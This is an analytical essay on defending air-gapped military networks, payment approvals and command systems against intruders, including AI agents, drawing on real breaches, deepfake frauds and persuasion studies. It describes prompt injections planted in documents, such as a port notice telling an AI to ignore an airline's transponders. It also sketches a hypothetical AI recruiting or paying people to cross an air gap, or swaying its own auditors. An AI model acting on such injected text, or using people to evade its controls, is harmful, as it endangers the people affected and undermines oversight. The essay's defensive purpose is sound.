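In 2008 a malicious program called agent.btz got onto the US military's classified networks. William Lynn, then deputy defense secretary, wrote two years later that it came from an infected memory stick plugged into a military laptop at a base in the Middle East. Windows computers at the time could run a program automatically when a user inserted a drive, and staff routinely moved the same drives between networks. The Pentagon banned removable drives that November. In 2010 it allowed some back under stricter rules and, partly in response to the breach, set up Cyber Command. The ban addressed the cause directly, but it also made work harder for people who had no other way to move files, which is one reason gateways exist.

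Stuxnet probably also reached the Natanz plant on a removable drive, perhaps through a contractor. It spread using several zero-days, changed the speed of the centrifuges and showed the operators recordings of normal readings. It needed no contact with its makers after it arrived because they knew the plant's equipment in detail and had written the whole attack in advance. The plant's controllers accepted new instructions without verifying their source, and the operators had no separate instrument to compare with their screens. To guard against such attacks, engineers can use maintenance laptops that never leave the site, install controllers that accept only approved programs, and add sensors that do not report through the same computers.

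The SolarWinds attack of 2020 entered networks through software updates, a route that almost every organisation trusts. Hackers whom the US government identified as Russian intelligence officers broke into the company SolarWinds and added their own code to updates for Orion, a program for managing networks. SolarWinds signed the updates as genuine, so they passed customers' checks, and about 18,000 customers installed them. The hackers went further into only a small share of these networks, including those of nine federal agencies by the White House's count. The campaign ran for most of the year until the security company FireEye, itself a victim, discovered it after investigating an unfamiliar phone registered to an employee's account.

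The added code had to contact an outside server for instructions. On a network with no route to the internet, the code would still have arrived with the update, but it could not have received those instructions. Software makers have since put more effort into guarding the systems that assemble their updates. Customers can also block servers from contacting the internet when they don't need to.

None of these attacks is known to have used AI. An AI agent that tried to repeat them would face a further difficulty, because it normally depends on a large model in a distant data centre and would lose contact with that model at the air gap. It would have to send in a finished program, as Stuxnet's makers did. Current models could help to write one, but the agent would first need accurate plans of a network it could not explore. It might find such plans on a contractor's unclassified computers.

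### The breach of Cloud One

The US Air Force began Cloud One in 2017 as a shared platform for its software, running on the computers of Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Oracle. On 27 November 2026, Reuters reported that hackers had broken into it. According to the report, carried by AsiaOne as *Hackers breach US Air Force flagship Cloud One computing platform* (2026), the platform runs scores of applications, including ones for pay and maintenance. One combines air defence radar and other data from across North America, and another tracks bombs and missiles at more than 200 Air Force locations worldwide. The breach was one of a series at US agencies that autumn, which Ma (2026) lists in *After the 'Black October' hacking spree, another wave of cyberattacks*.

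One of Reuters' sources said the intruders had used a software vulnerability to reach the control plane, the part of a computing platform that administrators use to manage everything running on it. In theory, someone with that access could check which aircraft were fit to fly or track spare parts. Reuters could not find out whether the intruders did this, who they were, or whether they stole anything.

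The discovery halted work to move more back-office applications onto Cloud One, and some users lost their administrator rights. Personnel also could not update the applications already there, just as companies across the industry were disclosing a new batch of serious flaws. Investigators called in Cyber Command to assess the damage.

The next day the Associated Press gave a milder account. In ABC News' *Hackers got into the Air Force cloud computing system* (2026), a person familiar with the incident called it a minor nuisance that affected no classified or mission-critical system, and said the Pentagon's cyber defence command had dealt with the threat. The Pentagon neither confirmed nor denied the breach. It told the news agency AFP that its systems were safe and secure, according to The New Indian Express' *US military says cyber systems secure after reports of Air Force hack* (2026).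 The same article cites an NBC report that the attack could have exposed sensitive military information.

The accounts differ on timing too. The Associated Press's source dated the intrusion to early 2026, and Reuters' sources said it was discovered within about a month of their report. If both are right, the hackers had access for more than half a year before anyone noticed, including in May, when the contractor Leidos took over the platform from SAIC. Federal News Network, a specialist outlet, reported that contractors had found the breach earlier in the year. Nicolas Chaillan, a former Air Force chief software officer, said in DefenseScoop's *Cyber experts call for accountability following Cloud One breach* (2026) that the Air Force should be able to detect such intrusions in minutes. He has criticised its handling of the platform since resigning in 2021, so his view is informed but not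 neutral.

If the milder account is correct, separation kept hackers who controlled much of an unclassified platform out of classified systems. But the evidence for that account is thin. It comes from one anonymous person, and people who took months to find an intrusion may not know everywhere the intruders went. The claim that nothing mission-critical was affected is also odd, because the platform hosts an air defence application. Perhaps the live radar picture runs on a separately protected part, or perhaps the hackers never used their access. The public reports do not settle this.

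Taylar Rajic, of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, doubted the reassurance for another reason, asking in comments to DefenseScoop how well the Pentagon could be protecting its classified systems if hackers reached the less sensitive data so easily. That inference is weak, since classified networks have protections that Cloud One's unclassified applications lack. Rajic also made the stronger point that an adversary would value the personnel and logistics data anyway.

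The breach also shows how sharing a platform can weaken the separation between systems. An intruder who wanted both payroll records and munitions data would once have had to break into two systems. When both run on the same platform, an intruder who gains access to its control plane may be able to reach both. Chaillan and Rajic agreed that the hackers probably did not need AI.

### Zero trust and neglected maintenance

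After a boundary fails, the damage depends on what an intruder can do inside. A zero trust network limits this by checking every request, even one from inside. If a clerk's laptop asks for the munitions records, the system checks the person, the laptop and the clerk's need for that data, and it checks again next time. Administrators also divide the network into many small zones, so that a stolen password opens only one of them. The Pentagon has set itself a deadline of September 2027 to reach what it calls the "target level" of zero trust.

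Lieutenant General Paul Stanton runs DISA and the Pentagon's cyber defence command, and is responsible for defending SIPRNet, the Secret-level network. *DISA boss highlights need for training, standardization to prepare for new era* (Harper, 2026) reports that Stanton wants to let a corps commander accept risky data within the corps's own part of the network if the battle requires it. Anything sent from there to the rest of SIPRNet would have to go through a security check. This would put gateways inside the secret network as well as at its edge. Stanton also warned that such a system is hard to configure, and that giving it to a headquarters without training the staff would not work.

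Zero trust has the same weak point as Cloud One. It relies on software to decide which requests to grant, and an intruder who controls that software can approve their own. The software therefore needs stronger protection than anything it guards, and a separate record of its decisions that its administrators cannot alter.

Stanton said in September 2026 that the US military had for three decades failed to treat its networks as weapon systems and had put off maintaining them, "to our potential peril". DefenseScoop's *Decades of delayed maintenance has left Pentagon networks in ‘potential peril’* (2026) reports Stanton saying that defenders used to concentrate on critical flaws, but that attackers with AI can now chain together several flaws that look insignificant. Stanton also said the number of zero-days has grown tenfold. That is a much steeper rise than in newly published critical flaws,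 though the two counts measure different things.

Separation makes a network harder to maintain, because every fix has to cross the boundary and each crossing could bring in something harmful. Administrators who skip updates leave old flaws in place, but if they install every update immediately, they might let in one containing malicious code, like the update SolarWinds customers received in 2020. Testing each update on a copy of the network first is a sensible compromise, though the flaw stays open during testing.

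Stanton thinks the military will have to automate much of this work to keep up with attackers who use AI, but refuses to let an agent onto the network if its operators do not understand what it is doing, because a soldier under fire might be using a radio that depends on a setting the agent has just changed. Stanton also thinks it matters little whether people directed an attacking AI or it went rogue, because the defences are the same. This is right about keeping an AI out, but less clear for an AI that the military itself has installed.

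### AI models on classified networks

Anthropic announced in June 2025 that US national security agencies were already using special versions of Claude in classified settings. A model running on a separated network cannot send messages to the internet, and people outside the network cannot query it directly. But new versions from the developer and new documents for the model to work on still have to cross the boundary.

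A new version of a large model is a file of numbers that may take up hundreds of gigabytes. The gateway can confirm that the file came from the developer and that nobody changed it on the way. It cannot rebuild the file in a safe format without risking changes to the model, and no reviewer can read the numbers and predict how the model will behave. SolarWinds' customers had a similar problem, because the product they received had a genuine signature but they could not judge its contents. The agency can test the model after it arrives, although it may behave well in one test and not in another. The agency can also keep the previous version and compare the two on the same work.

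Documents can also carry prompt injections, in which an attacker puts text in material an AI reads and the AI treats that text as an instruction. A foreign news article might include a sentence telling any AI that summarises it to leave out a certain port. The article contains no malicious code for the filters to detect. Rebuilding the file may remove invisible text, but it keeps visible text, including a sentence on page 300. A human reviewer could catch the sentence, but might not read that far.

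The air gap still limits the harm. An attacker who hijacks a model this way gets no reply, and the model has no easy way to send secrets out. But the model can give bad summaries and advice, or misuse any tools it has inside the network. An agency can reduce this risk by applying zero trust to the model itself. For example, a model that only summarises articles does not need permission to change a database or read files from another operation.

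Officials may also use software to help decide what counts as secret. On 5 October 2026 Steve Feinberg, the deputy defense secretary, ordered a pilot of the Automated Classification Management Environment (ACME), a set of AI-aided tools that the Air Force developed. According to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information* (2026), the pilot is to start on a small scale within six months. If the pilot succeeds, ACME will become the single authoritative reference for all the department's original classification decisions. Until now, only specially designated officials have made those decisions.

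Trying to automate classification is reasonable because the existing system works badly. Hundreds of officials use outdated programs, make many errors and often classify too much, and the department has a backlog of about 140 million paper pages. Too much secrecy can keep a warning from an ally who needs it. Josh Wallin, of the Center for a New American Security, told DefenseScoop that automation could help, and that most of the information is probably not very sensitive. Wallin also feared that AI might misclassify documents faster than people do, and that an adversary could piece together a secret from many documents that were each harmless alone.

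The pilot matters for separation because gateways rely on labels. If ACME marks a secret report as unclassified, a gateway that works correctly may let it through and log an ordinary transfer. A model could repeat that mistake on every report with similar wording, whereas a tired official might make it on only one. An outsider who learned which wording produced the lower label could exploit it without breaking into any system. Officials could look for such a pattern by checking a random sample of labels each week and a larger share of those that lower a document's classification, since a secret can't be retrieved once it has crossed.

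## Impersonation, persuasion and the people an AI would need

An AI that cannot cross an air gap may still find someone to carry a memory stick across it. It needs people wherever a system requires a physical act, a signature or a spoken order. Someone has to turn a hand-operated valve, a bank may release a large payment only when a named officer signs, and a unit in the field may move only when its commander orders it to. An AI can imitate the signature or the commander's voice, but a person still has to accept the imitation and act on it.

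An AI could get a person's help by deception, persuasion or payment. A deceived clerk thinks the transfer is genuine and will stop if she learns the truth. A persuaded clerk knows what she is doing and has come to think it right, while a clerk who takes money may think it wrong and do it anyway. The truth does not stop either of them, so the organisation has to rely on someone else noticing or refusing. The categories can overlap, since an AI could also pay people for harmless-looking errands without telling them the purpose.

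### The video call at Arup

In mid-January 2024 a finance employee in the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British engineering firm, received a message about a secret transaction. It appeared to come from the firm's chief financial officer in Britain, according to the South China Morning Post. The employee suspected phishing, according to the University of Hong Kong's *Engineering giant Arup falls victim to deepfake scam* (2024). His doubts went away after he joined a video conference with people who appeared to be the chief financial officer and several colleagues.

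Everyone else on the call was a fake. Business Insider, citing the broadcaster RTHK and the police, reported that the fraudsters had used AI to make the fakes from publicly available video and audio. Over about a week, the employee made 15 transfers to five local bank accounts, totalling 200 million Hong Kong dollars, which Fortune (2024) put at $25.6 million. He discovered the fraud when he contacted headquarters. The police received a report on 29 January, according to Hong Kong Free Press (2024). Computing's *Deepfake fraud costs engineering giant Arup £20m* reports that Arup said its internal systems had remained secure.

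The call seemed to confirm the request before the employee paid, but the people who sent the message had also sent the invitation to the call, so it was not an out-of-band check. Before any of the 15 transfers, he could have called a number from the firm's own directory. A cap on payments to new accounts would also have limited the loss, even if nobody had doubted the faces on the screen.

### The false Rubio

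In mid-June 2025 someone opened an account on the messaging app Signal under the display name "marco.rubio@state.gov" and used AI to imitate the voice of Marco Rubio, the US Secretary of State. According to CBS News' *"Unknown actor" using AI to impersonate Rubio, State Department cable shows*, the impostor contacted at least five people outside the department, including three foreign ministers, a governor and a member of Congress. The impostor left voicemails for at least two of them and sent another a text message with an invitation to talk on Signal. ASIS International reports that officials suspected the impostor wanted information or access to accounts.

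On 3 July the State Department sent a warning to all its embassies and consulates, according to Fortune (2025). Goldman (2025) found no public evidence that the messages had fooled any recipients.

Signal users can type anything as a display name, and the address in this one did not work. The foreign ministers could also have asked the American embassy whether Rubio had called, but it is unclear whether any of them did, or who first raised the alarm. The warning was the protection that visibly worked, because it told staff to alert outside partners to fake accounts. Avatier's *Deepfake voice* summarises an earlier FBI alert, issued in May, that described the same method, in which impostors posed as senior officials, built rapport and then tried to get into personal accounts.

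When real officials do sensitive business on an ordinary app such as Signal, their contacts have less reason to distrust an impostor who uses it. Hawaii Tribune-Herald's *Rubio impersonator using AI contacted foreign ministers, cable says* reports that Mike Waltz, then national security adviser, had recently set up a Signal group where officials discussed strikes on Yemen, and had accidentally added a journalist to it. The impersonator's five targets are too few to show that ministers are hard to fool.

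### Fideuram and other cases from 2026

Fraudsters took much more from an Italian bank in February 2026. Posing as the chief executive of Intesa Sanpaolo, they sent a WhatsApp message to the chairman of Fideuram, Intesa's private banking arm. They asked for urgent transfers abroad and claimed that technical problems prevented Intesa from making them itself. Il Post's *La truffa da 36 milioni alla banca Fideuram sembra uscita da un film* (2026) explains that a request for almost €100 million was plausible at a bank that manages €450 billion. The fraudsters then telephoned, using AI to clone the voice of a lawyer the chairman knew personally. Emails that seemed to come from the lawyer's firm supplied the account details. On the chairman's instruction, the finance director sent €95 million, mostly to China and Hong Kong.

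The thieves did not have to break into any computer system, as il Giornale's *La voce clonata che ha ingannato Fideuram* (2026) points out. The chairman heard the same story by WhatsApp, telephone and email, but it all came from the same people. The real lawyer knew nothing about the deal, so a call to his office would have exposed the fraud. Fideuram's internal controls raised the alarm only after the money had left. A Chinese bank sent back more than €40 million, and prosecutors froze another €13 million in Portugal. About €36 million is still missing after passing through foreign accounts into cryptocurrencies, according to Reuters' *AI messaging scam costs Italy's top bank Intesa millions, sources say* (2026).

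*Con Whatsapp e l'IA truffate tre banche* (il Giornale, 2026) describes two similar frauds that Milan prosecutors are investigating. In May a manager at another bank reportedly authorised about €24 million after fraudsters used a cloned voice, and a smaller bank lost about €2 million. *Southeast Asia's scammers' new disguise* (Beltran, 2026) describes a fake prime minister of Singapore who joined a Zoom call and helped take $3.8 million from a victim.

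In all these cases, people seem to have run the fraud and used AI to impersonate someone. We can't tell from these cases how often such attempts succeed, because failed ones rarely make the news.

### What the persuasion experiments measured

The impostors relied on people's existing willingness to obey a chief executive. Changing someone's mind is a different task, and researchers have measured it mostly with political opinions. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) describes three experiments with 76,977 adults in the UK. Participants rated their agreement with political statements on a 100-point scale before and after exchanging messages with one of 19 AI models told to persuade them. The statements covered 707 issues, and a conversation lasted nine minutes on average.

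Under average conditions, the AI moved people's views 9.4 points further than those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation. The researchers estimated that an AI combining everything that worked would move people's views by 15.9 points, or 26.5 points for those who had disagreed at the start. About 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained a month after the conversations.

Each tenfold increase in training computation made models only about 1.6 points more persuasive. Later training mattered more. Two versions of GPT-4o that were probably the same size differed by 3.5 points. The researchers trained a separate model to predict how far a reply would shift someone's opinion. The chatbot then drafted at least 12 replies at each turn and sent the one predicted to shift it most. This raised a small open model from about 6 points to 9, making it as persuasive as a version of GPT-4o.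 An attacker may therefore not need a leading company's model or have to get past its safeguards.

Instructing a model to use facts and evidence raised its persuasive effect from 8.3 points to 10.6. Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than half a point on average. The most persuasive models made many checkable claims, and more of those claims were false than with less persuasive models. When the researchers told GPT-4o to rely on information, the share of its claims that were accurate fell from 78% to 62%. The false claims were probably a by-product rather than the source of the persuasion, since telling a model to invent facts did not make it more convincing.

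Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) later tested newer models against skilled people in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. The AI beat elite debaters by 4.6 points and professional canvassers by 5.9. Its lead over debaters who had trained against it disappeared when the researchers limited it to human typing speed and message length. Participants could also give part of a £1 bonus to charity, and the AI raised about 15 pence more per person than the canvassers. But five to ten months after the political conversations, the AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9.

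A participant risks nothing by moving a slider, while an officer who breaks a launch or payment procedure may lose a career or go to prison. Opinions are a poor guide to action even when the stakes are low. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) found that AI could raise the signing of real petitions by 19.7 percentage points, but found no evidence that its effects on attitudes and behaviour were correlated. The participants had also agreed to take part and were free to read long messages. A duty officer who receives a long argument from a stranger has good reason to report it, and a procedure that accepts only short, formatted orders leaves no room for dozens of claims.

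The surveys might understate the danger from an AI that someone has come to trust. Their conversations were between strangers and lasted minutes, whereas an analyst may work with the same AI every day for a year. Hackenburg and colleagues note that existing relationships can make messages unusually effective, and that an AI with aims of its own might try to influence the people who audit it. Researchers can't estimate the size of that effect from nine-minute conversations about politics.

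### Calling back and agreed codes

In August 2026 a 67-year-old man in Kolkata sent 95,990 rupees to help with a supposed hospital emergency after hearing an acquaintance's cloned voice. Seth (2026), in *When your voice is no longer proof*, reports that the man contacted the real acquaintance only after sending the money. Seth advises ending the conversation and calling back on a number already saved in the phone. This works however good the imitation is, because the caller did not supply that number.

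Calling back to check a request fails if the number came from the suspicious message, or if an intruder has altered the staff directory or taken over the real person's telephone line. Switching to video does not solve the problem. India's Home Ministry warned in June 2026 that criminals were using deepfake videos and synthetic identities against financial systems, according to IANS's *AI deepfakes emerging as new threat to financial systems, warns Centre* (2026). Staff may also skip the call because the request is described as secret and urgent, or because a junior employee does not want to question a director. An employer can address this by making the call compulsory above a certain sum, so that staff can check a request without implying that they distrust the director.

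The call also confirms only that the real person gave the instruction. If the finance director had phoned the chairman of Fideuram, the chairman would have truthfully confirmed that he gave the order.

Two people can instead agree on a code in advance and ask for it before they act. An impostor using a cloned voice will not know the code, unless somebody wrote it in an email that the impostor has read. A code that people say aloud on every call soon stops being secret, so careful organisations use each one only once. An impostor can still trick the real director into revealing a fresh code and pass it on straight away. A code calculated from the amount and the receiving account prevents this, because it will not match if the impostor changes either. People also forget codes, and a colleague who waives the code to help in an emergency removes the protection when it is most needed.

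### Two approvers and one false message

Separation of duties divides a task so that no one person can complete it. At a bank, one employee might add a new payee and another release the money. This arrangement and the two-person rule, best known from nuclear weapons, work well against a single employee who has been bribed or persuaded, because the second person can refuse.

They protect much less against deception if both people get their information from the same source. At Fideuram, the finance director carried out the transfers on the word of a chairman who had already believed the false message.

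Requiring more signatures can add little protection when the approvers trust one another. Suppose, for illustration, that a forged request deceives the chairman one time in ten. If the finance director investigates it separately and is also wrong one time in ten, the forgery gets past both of them one time in a hundred. If the director instead approves nine out of ten of the chairman's requests without checking, the forgery succeeds about nine times in a hundred. A third approver who trusts the director just as much would lower that only to about eight.

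The second approver therefore needs to check the facts independently. In the Fideuram case, the finance director could have done this by calling Intesa's treasury on a number from the bank's own records. Approvers also need to see the original request, because a colleague's summary may leave out a strange detail that would have worried them. An organisation can lose this independence without noticing. If both approvers read a summary from the same AI, or look up telephone numbers in the same altered directory, they both get the same error. Shared accounts and holiday cover can also let one person give both approvals.

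### Vetting and monitoring for insiders

Vetting means checking people before giving them access, often by looking at debts, criminal records and foreign contacts. It is meant to find people an outsider could bribe or blackmail, but their circumstances can change after the check, and some people lie well. Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer, sold secrets to Moscow for nine years and passed two polygraph tests during that time.

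Monitoring for insider threats continues after hiring. Software flags unusual behaviour, such as a clerk copying thousands of files at night, and colleagues report what worries them. These warnings are useful only if someone acts on them. Jack Teixeira, an American airman who posted classified documents online, kept his access even after his superiors noticed him looking at intelligence he did not need and told him to stop. Neither his case nor Ames's involved AI.

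A deceived employee is harder to find with either method. Arup's employee would have had no guilty motive for vetting to uncover, and making transfers was part of his job. Monitoring is more likely to work if it covers transactions as well as people, for example by holding the first large payment to an unfamiliar account until someone has checked it.

An AI would need money to pay people, and the missing Fideuram funds show that thieves can turn stolen deposits into cryptocurrency, which can be used to pay someone without a bank transfer. Finding someone with the right access who will take the money is harder, and anyone the AI approached might report it. Hiring outsiders for small legal jobs, such as delivering a parcel or installing a device, would be easier because the target organisation never vets or monitors them. A guard can stop such a job by refusing to let an unexpected contractor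 in until the host confirms the visit.

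## Military command: false pictures, altered advice and forged orders

A crew that thinks an aircraft is about to attack may have only minutes to check, whereas a bank can usually hold a payment for an hour while someone telephones the director. In conventional (non-nuclear) command, a sensor reports an object, and a headquarters combines that report with others into one picture. Staff or software then recommend an action, a commander decides, the headquarters sends an order and a unit carries it out. An intruder could interfere at any of these steps or in the links between them.

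| Link | What an intruder could falsify | What an intruder could block | What would expose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor report | The position, speed or identity of an object | Data from one radar | A sensor of a different kind |
| Combined picture | An aircraft that does not exist | The track of a real aircraft | The sensors' own displays |
| Recommendation | The ranking of threats | Advice at a busy moment | The reports behind the advice |
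| Decision | A message from a trusted colleague | Contact with advisers | A call on a separate line |
| Order | The text or the sender | Delivery | A failed signature, or no acknowledgement |
| Action | Target coordinates or a unit's map | Reports back to headquarters | What the crew can see for itself |

Staff may not notice a deleted track, because the screen then looks just as it would if the sky were empty.

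### One false aircraft

Suppose an intruder inside an air defence network wants a missile battery to fire at an aircraft that does not exist. The invented aircraft appears 150 kilometres out to sea, heading for a port at 900 kilometres an hour, so the headquarters has ten minutes to respond before it would reach the port.

The intruder first adds false reports of an aircraft to the data from a coastal radar. An AI agent could easily make the aircraft appear to turn and climb as a real one would. But the radar's crew would see no echo at that position, and a second radar covering the same water would detect nothing there. If the radar signs its reports cryptographically, the headquarters will reject any that the intruder inserted on the way. It will accept false reports if the intruder controls the radar's computer, because that computer signs them.

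At the headquarters, software matches reports from different sensors and draws one track for each object. If only one of two radars reports an object, its track should carry a warning. The intruder might therefore prefer to attack the matching software, where a single change could make a false track appear confirmed by both. Cloud One, the breached Air Force platform, hosts an application that combines radar data in this way. Officers could still discover the fraud by telephoning each radar site to ask what its crew sees.

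The decision support system then works as designed. It finds no flight plan, ranks the track as the most urgent threat and identifies the battery best placed to fire. An engineer who checked this software for tampering would find none.

The commander can check whether the aircraft is real by asking civil air traffic control, calling it on the emergency radio frequency or sending a fighter to look. If a fighter is close enough, its pilot can confirm that nothing is there. Radio silence doesn't show that the aircraft is false, since a hostile pilot would not answer either. If the commander gives the order to fire, the intruder doesn't need to forge one, because the commander's order is genuine and has a valid signature.

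The last check is a physical one, the battery's own radar. Many air defence missiles need that radar to follow the target, and here it has nothing to follow. The attack would probably end with a false alarm and perhaps some diverted flights. Some newer systems let a battery fire using data from a distant radar, which extends its reach but weakens this check.

An intruder could instead relabel a real airliner as hostile. Extra radars would help little, because they would show only that an aircraft is there. The headquarters would need independent evidence of its identity, such as its transponder signal, its flight plan or the airline's timetable.

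Crews have fatally misidentified aircraft even when no intruder had tampered with their systems. In 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing 290 people. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports that the ship's combat system had correctly identified a civilian airliner, but the crew rejected its output under extreme stress. In 2003, errors in the automated tracking and identification systems of Patriot missile batteries contributed to two accidents that killed three people. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) also blame an established practice of defaulting to the automatic settings. In one of the accidents, the crew lacked the communications equipment that would have shown it the wider air picture. A rule of always trusting the system, or always trusting the crew, would therefore have failed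 in one of these years.

### Maven and the speed of targeting

American forces now use AI to combine reports and recommend actions, mainly through the Maven Smart System, made by the software company Palantir. Maven merges data streams and intelligence for commanders and speeds up the choice of targets (Harper 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). A 2024 contract covered thousands of users at five of the military's joint commands (Albon 2024, *Palantir wins contract to expand access to Project Maven AI tools*). By January 2026 about 50,000 people used it. By September, after the United States had gone to war with Iran, the number had passed 100,000.

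Maven was still spreading in late 2026. The Marine Corps opened it to all its commands in October (Terrill, *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*, 2026), and the Coast Guard was pursuing it too (Harper, *Coast Guard’s updated Force Design plan includes Maven Smart System*, 2026). In March, Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg had directed officials to make Maven a formal, permanent programme by the end of the fiscal year in September. The Pentagon also uses it for logistics, readiness and budgeting (Edwards, *Cameron Stanley*, 2026).

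The Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, says in Croxton's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (2026) that Maven has replaced "six, eight, ten" older data-analysis systems. One shared system is easier to learn and maintain. But staff who used separate systems might have noticed when two of them disagreed, and an intruder had to break into more than one to deceive all the staff.

Stanley also said that Maven helped the military strike 13,000 targets in 38 days of the Iran war, or about one every four minutes. Many teams worked at once, so each officer had more than four minutes to decide, but the pace shows how much advice people had to review. According to Kahn and colleagues, before 2026 about 20 people in the Army's 18th Airborne Corps used Maven to match the performance of a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 people during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Some of those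 2,000 people presumably caught errors just by handling the reports.

### Hidden instructions in a report

A recommendation can be wrong even when every sensor and weapon works. One possible cause is prompt injection, which can affect any language model that reads material outsiders wrote.

Suppose a model helps rank aircraft tracks and reads messages from allied units, notices from ports and remarks on flight plans. An attacker who cannot enter the classified network adds a sentence to a port notice, telling any AI that reads it to disregard a certain airline's transponder signals on the grounds that they are faulty. The gateway lets the notice through because it contains only ordinary text. The model then describes one of the airline's flights as an unidentified aircraft with an unreliable signal and moves it to the top of the list.

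In this example, the radar data are correct and nobody has touched a database or a weapon, but the officer sees only a plausible summary. Data poisoning, which corrupts the data a model learns from or consults, could lead to the same bad advice without a hidden instruction.

Developers can train a model to ignore instructions in documents, but not with complete reliability, because the model receives its orders and the documents as the same kind of input. Designers can limit the damage by having ordinary software with fixed rules identify aircraft, so that the model can comment on an identification but not change it. They can also link each statement in a summary to its source report, which lets an officer read the original before acting.

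Another check is to rerun the ranking, leaving out a different outside document each time. If the airliner falls from first place to fortieth without the port notice, someone should read the notice. With 50 documents this takes 50 extra runs, which is reasonable for planning tomorrow's strikes but may be too slow when an aircraft is ten minutes away. An attacker could also defeat the check by planting the same claim in two documents.

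### Whether people notice bad advice

These checks help only if someone is willing to doubt the machine. Automation bias is trusting a machine's advice more than its reliability justifies. The opposite error, algorithm aversion, is rejecting good advice because it comes from a machine.

Horowitz and Kahn studied both errors with 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had to tell their own country's military aircraft from an enemy's by shape. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten rounds with seven or ten seconds in each to identify an aircraft that had some of its features hidden. In most rounds an adviser then gave an opinion, and participants could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the adviser was right, whether it was an AI or a human analyst, and whether they described it as extensively tested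 or still in testing.

Participants changed their answers 23% of the time. When the advice came from an AI, the estimated rate was 20% for people with the least background in AI, 25% for those with somewhat more, and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that people who know a little about AI are the most likely to rely on it too much. Confidence in one's own ability also mattered. People who got every practice round right changed their answers after AI advice 18% of the time, compared with over 25% for those who got none right.

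Changing an answer was not always a mistake, because the advice was sometimes correct. Participants got only 2.65 of the five practice rounds right on average, hardly better than guessing, so it was reasonable for many of them to defer to a well-tested adviser. The factors in the researchers' models explained only about 2% of the variation in switching, so a person's knowledge of AI is a poor predictor of whether they will switch in a given round.

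Trained officers might behave differently. In May 2025 Kahn and colleagues gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 of the earlier participants, all aged 25 or under and with some university education. The cadets followed wrong advice in 3.9% of the easier rounds with AI advice, and the comparison group did so in 9.0%. Counting only the rounds in which the AI was wrong, the estimated rates were about 8% and 18%.

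Both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of these rounds, which Kahn and colleagues count as algorithm aversion. That figure is probably too high, because the analysis seems to include people whose first answer was already correct and who had nothing to change. The 702 members of the public each did five easier rounds, and about 45% of rounds included AI advice. That makes roughly 1,580 easier rounds with advice, close to the 1,592 that the analysis covers.

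The cadets started out better at the task, getting 77% of practice answers right against 52%, but they were still less prone to automation bias after the researchers adjusted for this. The result is encouraging, but the volunteers were in their early twenties, looking at pictures with no lives at stake, so it is little evidence of how a tired colonel who has used the same system for a year would behave. The test also could not measure failures to act when a machine gives no warning, which is the error a deleted track would cause.

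Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested. Trusting a well-tested system is normally good judgement, but an intruder who alters one benefits from its reputation. Kahn and colleagues also cite a review that found more automation bias when a system was consistently accurate. An attacker who falsified one recommendation in a thousand might therefore do better than one who falsified many. Armed forces could prepare by adding false tracks to exercises without warning and recording who questions them. Airports do something similar with X-ray software that adds a picture of a weapon to the image of a harmless bag.

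### Signed orders and the authority to question them

An intruder might also forge an order. The main protection is a digital signature. The commander's equipment uses a secret key to calculate a code from the exact text of the order, and the receiving unit checks the code with a matching public key. If anyone changes a word, the check fails. The order also needs a time and a serial number, or an intruder could record a genuine order to advance and send it again the next day.

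A digital signature proves only that someone used the signing key. An intruder who controls the commander's computer could display one order on the screen and have the commander sign another. A separate signing device with its own display makes this much harder, provided the commander reads what it shows. Units also need a quick way to cancel the key of a captured headquarters.

Some of the most dangerous forged orders would change the rules for firing without naming a target. NATO air defence units work under standing settings that control when they may fire. Under "weapons tight" they may fire only at aircraft they have identified as hostile, and under "weapons free" they may fire at anything they have not identified as friendly. A forged change from tight to free would put every aircraft with a broken transponder at risk. A forged change to "weapons hold", which allows fire only in self-defence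 or on a direct order, could leave a port open to a real raid. Units should therefore confirm both changes through a separate channel, and they usually have more time to do so than when an aircraft is approaching.

Rules of engagement, which state when a unit may use force, add a check that does not depend on who sent the order. If the rules require two independent kinds of evidence that an aircraft is hostile, an air-defence crew can refuse to fire when it has only one. This check fails if both kinds of evidence reach the crew through the same compromised software.

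The crew also needs the authority to ask for confirmation without fear of punishment. It has time for a two-minute call when the aircraft is 150 kilometres away, but at 15 kilometres it has one minute and must rely on its rules and its own sensors. An enemy could exploit this caution to slow an army down by sending clumsy forgeries on purpose, since units that have recently uncovered several forged orders may start to question real ones. Practice in making the call quickly would reduce the delay. Units also need instructions for what to do when no answer comes, since an intruder may have cut the line.

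### Agents that defend military networks

The US Army wants AI agents to find intruders before they can alter a track or an order. Its Project Griffin is a pilot for agents that read data from the Army's network sensors and respond to attacks automatically. DefenseScoop's *Army wants fast AI cybersecurity agents that won’t run up token costs* (2026) reports that the agents would act through existing security tools, such as antivirus software. Brandon Pugh, the Army's principal cyber adviser, said they would respond with a human operator, or perhaps one day alone. The Army received more than 100 proposals and had narrowed the field to two companies by 12 October, according to DefenseScoop.

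The Army has practical reasons to automate this work. Vincent (2026) reports in *Pentagon elevates AI as a ‘fundamental requirement’ for cybersecurity staff training* that the Pentagon is short of 24,000 people in a cyber workforce of about 240,000. Its sensors also produce more data than analysts can read. But Wayne Sok, who manages the Army's defensive cyber products, warned that vulnerable agents would enlarge the attack surface: "if the adversaries attack our agents, now we're exposed". To stop an attack, an agent needs permission to block accounts or disconnect machines, and an intruder who took it over would gain those permissions.

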